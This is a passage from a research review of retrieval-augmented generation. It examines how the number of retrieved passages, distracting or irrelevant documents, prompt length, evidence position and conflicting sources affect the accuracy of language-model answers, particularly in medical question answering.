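Now suppose a better retriever finds the answer 85% of the time with one passage and 90% of the time with three. Expected accuracy is 0.81 at k = 1 and 0.78 at k = 3, so the best k is 1. Because more questions already have their answer in the prompt, an extra passage can hurt more of them. This raises the break-even gain to 5.4 points, but the second and third passages add only 2.5 points each. The better retriever still gives higher accuracy at both values of k. Accuracy can therefore fall after the first passage even when the retriever is good, as may happen on PubMedQA, where the source article usually ranks first.

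If d is zero, the same formula produces a rising curve in the first example, with accuracy going from 0.60 to 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. Most of Cao and colleagues' models behaved roughly this way.

The formula gives implausible results for long prompts. With d fixed at 0.04, it predicts that a generator with the answer among 28 passages would do worse than one without the answer. Leto and colleagues found a much gentler decline between 10 and 100 passages, so the loss per passage must be smaller in that range or shrink as the prompt grows. The formula also keeps b constant, although irrelevant passages could interfere with the generator's ability to answer from its training.

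### Finding more answers and giving fewer

An experiment with general-knowledge questions produced the curve that the formula predicts, though perhaps for a different reason. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) tested a small model, FLAN-T5-base, on 500 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. Muthyam pooled the 20,958 paragraphs that come with SQuAD's questions into one collection and varied the number of retrieved chunks from two to five.

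In the table below, the hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one chunk came from the correct paragraph. The last column is F1 divided by the share of prompts that contained the answer. It approximates the model's F1 when the prompt contained the answer, assuming F1 was close to zero otherwise.

| k | Hit rate | Answer in the prompt | F1 | F1 ÷ answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
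| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 0.54 |

The hit rate rose at every step, but F1 peaked at three chunks and then fell well below its starting value. Tuning the retriever by hit rate alone would have led to the setting with the lowest F1 of the four.

But the last column doesn't show the steady loss that the formula assumes. The loss was about 1% with the third chunk and about 15% with the fourth. That looks more like the effect of a limit, and the setup did cut inputs off at 512 tokens. The average input was 425 tokens with four chunks and 470 with five, so the longer prompts may well have exceeded the limit. Muthyam names truncation as a possible cause. The question came after the passages, so if the software cut from the end, as such software usually does, the model would have lost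 part of the question. Models with longer input limits wouldn't have this problem at k = 4.

Evidence can also be lost before the search begins, in which case no value of k can recover it. Muthyam found that splitting the paragraphs into 80-token chunks and discarding very short pieces destroyed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions. With 140-token chunks, it destroyed the answers to three.

### Weaker retrievers need more passages

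The formula also predicts that the best k falls as the retriever improves. Killingback, Zamani and colleagues tested several retrievers with small generators meant to run on phones in *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Accuracy was still improving at five passages with BM25, the weakest retriever. It peaked at around three with ColBERT, which compares texts using many vectors instead of one, and at one or two with their own retriever, the strongest.

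The clearest comparison uses the same generator throughout, a 135-million-parameter model that reads compressed versions of the passages. Scores are the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| Questions | Retriever | Score with one passage | Best score, up to five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | ColBERT | 0.297 | 0.333 at k = 4 |
| Natural Questions | Killingback and colleagues' own | 0.343 | 0.343 at k = 1 |
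| TriviaQA | ColBERT | 0.485 | 0.518 at k = 3 |
| TriviaQA | Killingback and colleagues' own | 0.515 | 0.518 at k = 2 |

The weaker retriever matched the stronger one on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, once it could supply three passages. It nearly matched it on Natural Questions with four.

Killingback and colleagues explain this by imagining a perfect retriever that always ranks the one relevant document first, so every later document can only add noise. In the formula, C is already 1 at the first passage.

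With their own retriever, the score on Natural Questions fell from 0.343 with one passage to 0.293 with five, an average loss of about 4% per extra passage. That happens to match the invented value of d, but the loss was less than 3% per passage up to k = 3 and about 5% after that. The generator was trained with one to three passages, so the fourth and fifth may have lowered the score partly because they exceeded the number used in training.

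Kim and colleagues ran a related test on medical multiple-choice questions, varying the number of retrieved passages (k) from 1 to 64 for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With ordinary retrieval, the gains over no retrieval were small at every k. When they improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, the gains generally increased with k. We would expect this if later passages contain useful evidence that noise normally cancels out, but because they made both changes at once, the better queries may explain some of the improvement.

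### When a small k misses too much

The argument so far supports small values of k. Questions that need several facts are different, because finding one fact isn't enough to answer them.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question requires two to four facts from different articles. An embedding retriever that returned ten chunks found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. For questions that require an inference across articles, it found all the needed facts for only 8%.

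The table also gives the accuracy of three commercial models from 2025 at each depth, measured on a sample of 50 questions. In the last row, the models received every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 others.

| k | Questions with all facts found | Share of facts found | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 36.3% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 49.6% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
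| 25 | 44% | 68.1% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 76.3% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 84.4% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 96.3% | 78% | 68% | 70% |
| Articles supplied | 100% | 100% | 82% | 68% | 80% |

Accuracy never fell as k increased, even though nearly all of the 200 chunks must have been irrelevant to any given question. For these models, d seems to be close to zero, at least for news articles. Suppose d is 0.01, a and b are as before, and the system has complete evidence for 19% of questions at k = 10. The next passage then has to raise that share by only 0.3 percentage points to be worth including. Between 10 and 50 chunks, the share rose by an average of almost one point per chunk across the full question set.

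The study is a strong argument against always keeping k small, but its evidence doesn't fully support its title. Each question in the sample is worth two percentage points, so the gap between 78% and 82% is two questions. The models in the last row also didn't have to find anything in the full collection, so the evidence they had isn't the only difference from the other rows. And GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly at k = 4, where it had all the facts for only 14%, so many of its correct answers evidently came from partial evidence, prior knowledge or guessing.

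The pattern held when Banerjee and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 200 questions. Going from 10 chunks to 200 raised accuracy from 53.0% to 72.5% for GLM-5.2 and from 47.5% to 67.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The smallest model, a version of Nemotron, improved only from 43.5% to 51.0%, even though it reached 75.5% when given the right articles, so finding the evidence was apparently not its only problem.

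More passages also made it harder for the models to cite their sources completely, which is a drawback for clinicians who want to check them. When the models had to cite the lines behind their answers, the share of GPT-5's answers that were both correct and fully cited fell from 34% at k = 4 to 22% at k = 200.

*AuthTrace* shows that both retrieval and answers were much worse when a question needed several documents. When one document was enough, ordinary retrieval found 91.0% of the evidence and the answers scored 72.8 out of 100. When a question needed three or more, retrieval found 31.9% and the answers scored 32.7. Answering from several documents is harder in itself, but when the model received exactly the right evidence, the score fell only from 81.6 to 69.8, so most of the loss came from retrieval.

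Precision hardly mattered in the main tests in *AuthTrace*, but it did matter when GPT-4.1-mini generated the answers. For questions that needed at least three documents, two systems each found about 70% of the evidence, the first with 13.9% precision and the second with 5.2%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.1 using the first system's results and 56.7 using the second's.

### Is retrieval or reading the bottleneck in medicine?

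Nourbakhsh and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Banerjee and colleagues. They conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence, because changing the generator affected their medical scores a lot, while changing the retriever or the collection hardly affected them. I don't think their results establish this. Their comparison has no known-evidence condition, and several retrievers can perform alike because they all miss what the question needs. Kim and colleagues' figures make that quite plausible for exam questions. Their large gain on BioASQ, whose questions are based on the PubMed literature they searched, also suggests that finding the right text can matter.

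An experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues provides better evidence of a reading problem. They put 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered with the question alone, with the entire guideline document, or with three retrieved chunks.

| Model | Question only | Entire document | Three chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 54% | 71% |
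| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 47% | 54% |

The entire document should contain everything in the three chunks, yet all three models did better with the chunks. The gain was large only for Llama, at about ten questions, compared with four or five for the other two. Still, small models clearly can lose accuracy when too much other text surrounds the evidence in the prompt. The larger models in Banerjee and colleagues' study had much less trouble with prompts of around 58,000 tokens.

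Sivakumar and colleagues separate the two problems by sorting responses by whether the retriever found the answer and whether the generator relied on the retrieved text. Retrieving more passages might help if the retriever missed the answer, but not if the retriever found it and the generator didn't use it. In their experiments, 33.9% of responses were "lucky guesses", produced without the answer in the retrieved text. Software decided whether a passage contained the answer, so it may have missed some evidence that was worded differently. Still, a system with many lucky guesses can look accurate even when its search has contributed very little.

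## How irrelevant passages disrupt the answer

A model can have the answer in its prompt and still get the question wrong because of the passages around it. Experiments that vary only k, the number of retrieved passages, can't show why, because raising k from one to 20 changes several things at once. It adds documents and lengthens the prompt, and it can also move the answer-bearing passage and bring in distractors that resemble it. To tell these four causes apart, researchers build prompts by hand, changing one of them and keeping the others as constant as they can.

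### How passages compete for attention

Language models combine information from different parts of a prompt through a calculation called attention. While processing one token, the model gives every token it can see a score, s, for how relevant it appears. It then converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents, which are stored as vectors, v:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j]

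output = sum of (weight of token i × vᵢ) over all tokens i

Attention weights always add up to 1, so giving more weight to one piece of text leaves less for the rest. In a toy calculation of what this could mean for retrieval, each passage is a single token and the passage containing the answer has a score of 4.

| Other passages in the prompt | Weight on the answer-bearing passage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
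| 4 distractors that score 2 | 0.65 |
| 19 distractors that score 2 | 0.28 |
| 4 distractors that score 2 and 15 that score 0 | 0.55 |
| 19 distractors that score 0 | 0.74 |

In the third row, for example, the weight is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 19e²), or 54.6 ÷ 195.0. Nineteen passages that look irrelevant take less weight from the answer than four that look relevant, so in this calculation how relevant the passages look matters more than how many there are.

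These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate how passages compete. Real models score individual tokens rather than whole passages, and they repeat the calculation many times in parallel and in successive layers. A model can still answer correctly when the relevant passage has a weight of 0.28, because that is more than seven times the weight of any single distractor.

### More documents at the same length

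*More Documents, Same Length* (2025) isolates the effect of the number of documents. Its questions come from MuSiQue, where each answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The prompts contained between 2 and 20 documents, but their total length and the position of the evidence stayed the same. When a prompt had fewer documents, the researchers filled the remaining length with more text from the same Wikipedia articles.

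Most of the models did worse as the number of documents increased, with losses of up to 20%, but Qwen2.5 performed about equally well throughout. That agrees with the depth experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-7B did best on multiple-choice questions with 25 or more abstracts.

The design rules out total length as the explanation, but it may not fully separate the number of documents from how closely they relate to the question. Twenty documents on related subjects probably contain more names and dates that could pass for the answer than a few long documents do. Scores rose in a further test that used random documents as the distractors. A large number of documents is therefore not always harmful in itself, and much of the loss probably depends on how closely related the added documents are.

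### Distractors that resemble the evidence

To study resemblance, researchers need a way to measure how distracting a passage is. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model one question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the distracting effect (DE) of passage p on question q as:

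DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE given q and p)

P is the probability that the model declines to answer. A DE near 0 means that the model almost always declines, as it should, and a DE near 1 means that it almost always answers. Because the model may sometimes answer correctly from its training rather than from the passage, Amiraz and colleagues use DE mainly to compare passages for the same question.

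They called a passage a hard distractor if its DE was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. They then put one distractor next to a passage that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with the answer passage alone, and the change in percentage points after adding a distractor. The change is averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Answer passage only | Change with a weak distractor | Change with a hard distractor |
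|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | −3.2 | −11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | −1.0 | −5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | −4.4 | −11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | −2.6 | −10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | −5.4 | −11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | −2.0 | −8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. Both prompts contained two passages, so neither prompt length nor the number of passages explains the difference. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell 8.7 points with one hard distractor, which shows that a model can cope with many documents and still be vulnerable to a misleading one.

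For one of the questions, models had to name the film that features the song "On the Road Again". The correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, is in the relevant passage. The hard distractor mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a film that people wrongly associate with the song, but Falcon-3-3B gave it as the answer. When the distractor was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in films, the model answered correctly. The hard distractor had a distracting effect (DE) of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, though the ranking of passages by DE was largely similar across models.

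Retrievers tend to rank the most distracting irrelevant passages near the top. Amiraz and colleagues found that higher-ranked irrelevant passages had a higher average distracting effect, and that reranking increased this effect in the first few positions. A retriever ranks an irrelevant passage first when it closely resembles the question, and that resemblance may therefore mislead the generator too. Better retrievers find the answer more often, but the irrelevant passages they return are also more distracting.

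The loss per added passage is unlikely to be constant. In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B the passage containing the answer, then added distractors, which were the highest-ranked passages without the answer. Accuracy was 56.4% with no distractors, 42.8% with one and 37.8% with 18. The first distractor lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, and the next 17 lowered it by only 5.0 more in total. A pattern like this could help explain why MedBioLM's scores fell sharply within the first five items, and why Leto and colleagues found a much more gradual decline between 10 and 100 passages.

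Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested how distractors that resemble the question affect answers in longer prompts. They used two small models and questions from SQuAD. Each prompt contained one snippet with the answer and 19 distractors, all about 50 words long. A filter removed any distractor that contained the answer text. In the hard condition, the distractors were BM25's top results. In the other condition, the researchers kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with passages from far down the ranking. Prompt length was nearly the same in both conditions.

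| Model and measure | Answer snippet only | 19 hard distractors | 4 hard and 15 distant | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 21% |
| Phi-2, F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 23% |

Making most of the distractors less similar to the question recovered about a fifth of the loss. The remaining loss could come from the number of snippets, the length of the prompt or the four hard distractors that remained. If the first few hard distractors cause most of the loss, as with Llama-2-7B, those four could explain much of the remainder.

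The recovery is also somewhat uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in exact match is 1 to 11 points for Phi-2 and −0.5 to 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so Qwen's gain could be chance, although its gain in F1 is clearer. When Repantis and colleagues used 80-word snippets with the Qwen model, exact match didn't recover at all and F1 rose by only 0.020. They suggest the longer snippets gave the model more context to identify the right passage, which left less room for improvement.

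Exact match overstates how often Phi-2 left out the correct answer. With 19 hard distractors, only 24.5% of its outputs matched a reference exactly, but 70.0% still included the correct answer.

### Longer prompts

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the added text contains no competing answers. The researchers took problems that models could usually solve and split each one into the necessary information and the question. They put the information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The problems included school mathematics, programming, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50.

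Du and colleagues first checked whether the models could still find the information by asking them to repeat it and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems. But it was less able to use the text it had found, and its accuracy on MMLU was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

Essays may still distract the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7% on every task. The researchers then masked the filler, setting its attention weight to zero so that the model could not use it. The next table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, as the masked section grew.

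| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 62.8% | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 86.1% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 53.8% | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 64.5% | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |

Du and colleagues link these losses to what models learn in training about where relevant text usually appears. A model trained mostly with evidence close to the question may use that evidence less well when it is 30,000 tokens away. Competition for attention can't explain the losses, because text with an attention weight of zero doesn't reduce the attention on the evidence.

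In another test, Du and colleagues put the blank spaces at the beginning, so that the evidence stood directly before the question. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. However, the blank spaces were not masked, so the models could still attend to them. No single test removed both the distance and the possibility of attending to filler. The effect of "length alone" may therefore combine the effects of distance and of attention to blank text.

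Larger commercial models' scores generally fell less. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 2.1 points on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 at most 3.9. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU at the longest setting but no more than 6.0 on any other task, so something besides length probably caused the large MMLU drop.

How relevant these results are to medical retrieval depends on the size of the prompt. Five textbook passages of 1,000 characters each come to little more than 1,000 tokens, well below the shortest filler in the table, so length is unlikely to explain much of a loss that appears within the first five short passages. Length could matter much more with 25 or 50 abstracts, or with whole web pages like those in HealthContradict.

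### The position of the evidence

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues found that models tend to use information better when it is at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) examined whether position matters for retrieved passages. They used general-knowledge questions from three sets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the answers.

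In a controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B received one relevant passage and four distractors. The relevant passage moved from position 1 to position 5, next to the question, first with four weak distractors and then with one hard distractor among them.

| Position of the relevant passage | Weak distractors only | Hard distractor at position 3 | Hard distractor at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
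| 2 | 79.0% | 73.8% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | – | 71.6% |
| 4 | 79.9% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 76.7% | – |

With weak distractors, the model was most accurate when the relevant passage was first or last, but position changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 7.9 points, and in most arrangements the drop was larger when the distractor was at the end than in the middle. The model's positional bias therefore applies to misleading passages too. In prompts without a relevant passage, a hard distractor had a distracting effect (DE) of 36–44% at the beginning or end and 28–34% in the middle.

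Some systems try to put the highest-ranked passages where the model will use them most. These passages include the most useful ones but also many of the most distracting ones, so moving them increases the influence of both on the answer. With the best retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten.

The researchers compared several ways of ordering the top five results, including two based on the position effects they had measured. None did significantly better than random shuffling for any of the four models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 7B was 71.0% accurate with shuffled passages, 71.3% with the best-ranked passage next to the question, and 71.7% with the order expected to favour relevant passages most.

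The position of the evidence is thus a weak explanation for losses in ordinary retrieval with five or ten short passages. It may matter more at k = 100, where evidence in the middle is much farther from both ends, but these tests used fewer passages.

### Can random documents help?

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that random documents can make answers more accurate. This is surprising even if resemblance makes distractors harmful, because that would only explain why unrelated documents do little damage. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, they class a passage about the colour of his wife's horse as distracting and a passage on an unrelated subject as random.

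*Rethinking Relevance*, which summarises the same research, reports that Llama-2-7B answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved Wikipedia passages. Adding 15 random passages raised this to 25.3%, a relative gain of about 35%. This was still less than half of the 56.4% that the model achieved when given only the passage containing the answer. But with one retrieved passage, adding one random passage lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 13.1%.

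The researchers tested the models under unusual restrictions. They prompted the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if they found none, and cut off every response after 15 tokens. They also compressed the models to 4-bit precision to save memory, and gave the chat version of Llama-2 its instructions as plain text, without the formatting used in its training.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and found the same benefit from adding random documents under the original conditions. They then used the proper chat formatting, allowed up to 100 tokens, rewrote the instruction and tested four newer models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). With these changes, accuracy without random documents improved, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several of the newer models and became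 much weaker for Llama-3.

A substantial part of the errors in the original setup were truncated or malformed responses. Random documents may therefore have helped partly by changing how the models wrote their answers, without helping them find the right information. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the results don't support a general benefit from noise. Their evidence is convincing because they produced the effect and then weakened it by changing the settings.

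The distractor results for Llama-2-7B came from the same settings, so the 13.6-point loss from a single distractor may also be partly an artefact. The losses of roughly 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues found are a better guide for newer models.

Random text might be less harmful than related text, even if it doesn't improve answers. The results of Repantis and colleagues and of *More Documents, Same Length* suggest this. Amiraz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *The Power of Noise*, describe that earlier study simply as showing that random passages do not reduce answer quality, which is a much weaker claim than a 35% improvement. A medical experiment contradicts even the weaker claim.

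### Unrelated documents in a medical test

Besides their main comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a smaller test with 100 PubMedQA questions. They chose questions for which, in the judgment of a language model, all four retrievers had found enough information to answer correctly. They measured accuracy with the retrieved results and then again after mixing in 20 unrelated documents. These are the figures for BM25:

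| Model | No retrieval | Retrieved results | With 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.410 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.410 | 0.660 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.410 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.250 |

Llama-3.1-70B went from 66 correct answers to 26, compared with 41 when it had no documents. The other three retrievers gave similar results. Accuracy fell for all 20 combinations of model and retriever, and each ended below the model's score without retrieval. Some individual drops are small enough to be chance, since each question is worth a full percentage point, but chance doesn't explain such a consistent pattern.

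The middle column comes close to the known-evidence condition that the main comparison lacked. It supports the researchers' view that some models use evidence poorly, because neither Qwen model benefited from results that supposedly contained the answer. However, a language model rather than a medical expert decided whether the results were sufficient, which weakens this support.

The drop after adding unrelated documents is harder to interpret because the twenty extra documents also lengthen the prompt, so the test can't separate the effect of document count from that of prompt length. Neither seems enough to cause the drop on its own. In the depth experiment, the same Llama-3.1-70B did best on multiple-choice questions when given 25 or more abstracts, and those were search results, which should be more distracting than unrelated documents. The difference may come from the questions, the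 required answers or how the researchers arranged the documents.

Llama-3.1-70B's score of 0.26 also suggests that the extra text did more than hide the evidence, because the model could have answered from its own knowledge and scored about 0.41, as it did without retrieval. Its score is even below the one third expected from picking yes, no or maybe at random. Long, mostly irrelevant prompts may have led it to answer "maybe" too often, or to write something that the scoring did not accept. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't show which happened.

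### Errors and omissions in medical answers

The expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues shows in more detail what goes wrong, because the experts checked individual statements in longer answers. With 16 retrieved passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. On the full set of 308 MedBullets questions, which have a single correct option, Llama's accuracy dropped from 49.4% to 45.8% and GPT-4o's from 71.1% to 70.5%.

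The researchers required the models to cite sources, which showed which passages the models presented as support for their answers. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B). They also failed to cite more than half of the relevant passages they received (GPT-4o cited 48.5% and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%).

Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were less often factual than those that cited a relevant one. The difference was small for GPT-4o (95.2% compared with 97.1%) and larger for Llama-3.1-8B (85.3% compared with 94.0%). In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that used a 400 mg dose to examine how the body processes the drug but did not address which dose was safe. The passage mentioned the right drug and a plausible dose, much like a hard distractor in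 the controlled experiments.

Llama-3.1-8B made a cruder mistake when it included material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy in its answer to the poison ivy question. A model may therefore use a passage that a person would probably dismiss immediately as irrelevant.

These are associations, and the researchers did not add or remove passages to test their effect. Harder questions may produce both worse search results and more errors. A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since the model could have written the statement from memory and attached a source. The experts agreed only moderately on whether statements were factual, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51.

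Kim and colleagues also checked for missing information by measuring how fully the same model covered each question's must-have facts with and without retrieval. They counted a fully covered fact as 1 and a partly covered one as 0.5.

| Evidence for the must-have fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
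| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the importance of citing the evidence. The researchers sorted the facts by what the model cited in its answer with retrieval, and a model is more likely to cite evidence for a fact that it would include anyway. The rows would therefore differ somewhat even if retrieval had no effect.

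The last row doesn't have this problem, because retrieval finished before the model began to write. When the retriever found nothing to support a fact, Llama-3.1-8B covered that fact 7.3 points less fully than it had without any passages. The model evidently knew some of these facts but left them out when given 16 passages about something else. Such an omission makes a long answer less complete, but in a short answer the missing fact may be all that was asked for.

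## What contradictory evidence does to the answer

Unlike an irrelevant passage, a contradictory passage offers a competing answer. It can contradict another retrieved passage or what the model learned in training. Someone who knows no medicine can compare two passages and notice that they disagree, but noticing that a single passage is wrong takes prior knowledge. Both kinds of contradiction can occur in one prompt, as with HealthContradict's question about coffee and weight loss.

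### Why medical sources disagree

Many contradictions disappear once a reader looks at what each study examined. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched a database of published findings for pairs, such as a drug and a disease, with both positive and negative results. They turned each pair into a question with two to four PubMed abstracts. A language model then sorted the resulting 88,617 sets into four groups.

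| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible findings | 37% | Interferon treatment often comes with a low white blood cell count. Adding a compound called matrine reduces this risk. |
| Apparent conflict | 51% | Oxidized LDL cholesterol increases the release of the protein cytochrome c in muscle cells from human arteries. In a type of immune cell, the protein moved less. |
| Substantive conflict | 10% | In some rat studies the hormone ANP stimulated renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. In others it inhibited renin. |
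| Insufficient evidence | 3% | The question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts cover prolactin's effect on sodium. |

In half of the sets, the findings seemed to conflict only because the studies were done under different conditions. Differences in patients' ages, doses or outcomes can have the same effect as differences in cell type. Because the team searched for opposing findings, these proportions don't show how often medical papers disagree in general.

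Guidance also changes over time. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), on which authoritative guidelines contradict each other. Britain's 2007 national guideline recommended graded exercise therapy for many patients, but its 2021 replacement advises against it. A search of a collection that holds both versions can return either one, and similarity scores do not favour the newer.

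Other conflicts arise because sources differ in quality. An early laboratory result may contradict a randomized trial. Some sources are wrong, like the web page in HealthContradict that describes vaping as "not something harmful at all".

Some disagreements leave no single correct short answer. Without the cell type, the question about oxidized LDL can't be answered with "increases" or "decreases", and Zhang, Ma and colleagues had to add such details before they could score answers to questions like this. Ambiguous names cause a similar problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor, and a falsified one gives 1998. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

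### More passages bring more disagreement

Suppose that each passage has a 10% chance of supporting a wrong answer, whatever the other passages contain. The chance that at least one of k passages does so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^k

That is 10% at k = 1, 41% at k = 5 and 81% at k = 16. Suppose also that 20% of passages support the right answer and the remaining 70% support neither. The prompts then divide as follows:

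| k | No evidence either way | Right answer only | Wrong answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% | 16% | 25% |
| 16 | under 1% | 18% | 2% | 79% |

When only one passage is retrieved, it can contradict what the model learned in training but not another passage. By k = 16, most prompts contain both the right and the wrong answer, and evidence for the wrong answer rarely appears alone.

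The independence assumption is probably a poor one, because web pages copy each other and articles from the same period can share the same outdated advice. Wrong passages therefore tend to cluster around certain questions. If 20% of passages were wrong for half of all questions and none were wrong for the other half, the average would still be 10%. But only 49% of prompts would contain a wrong passage at k = 16, and the affected questions would get about three each.

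### A correct page against an incorrect one

*When Evidence Conflicts* tests each of these situations separately, using HealthContradict's 920 pairs of web pages. The researchers gave six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters a question with no page, the correct page, the incorrect page, or both pages in either order. The prompt required the models to answer only yes or no and, when given a page, to base the answer on it. The last column shows how often swapping the order of the two pages changed the answer.

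| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first | Answers changed by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3% | 82.8% | 34.2% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 83.4% | 90.4% | 42.8% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 81.8% | 92.0% | 44.2% | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 94.9% | 41.1% | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
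| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 95.2% | 56.2% | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 94.5% | 36.5% | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |
| Mean | 82.4% | 91.6% | 42.5% | 82.5% | 71.4% | 18.6% |

On average, a correct page raised accuracy by 9 points and an incorrect page lowered it by 40. This is partly because models that already get 82% right can gain at most 18 points but can lose up to 82. It is also partly because the prompt instructed the models to rely on the page.

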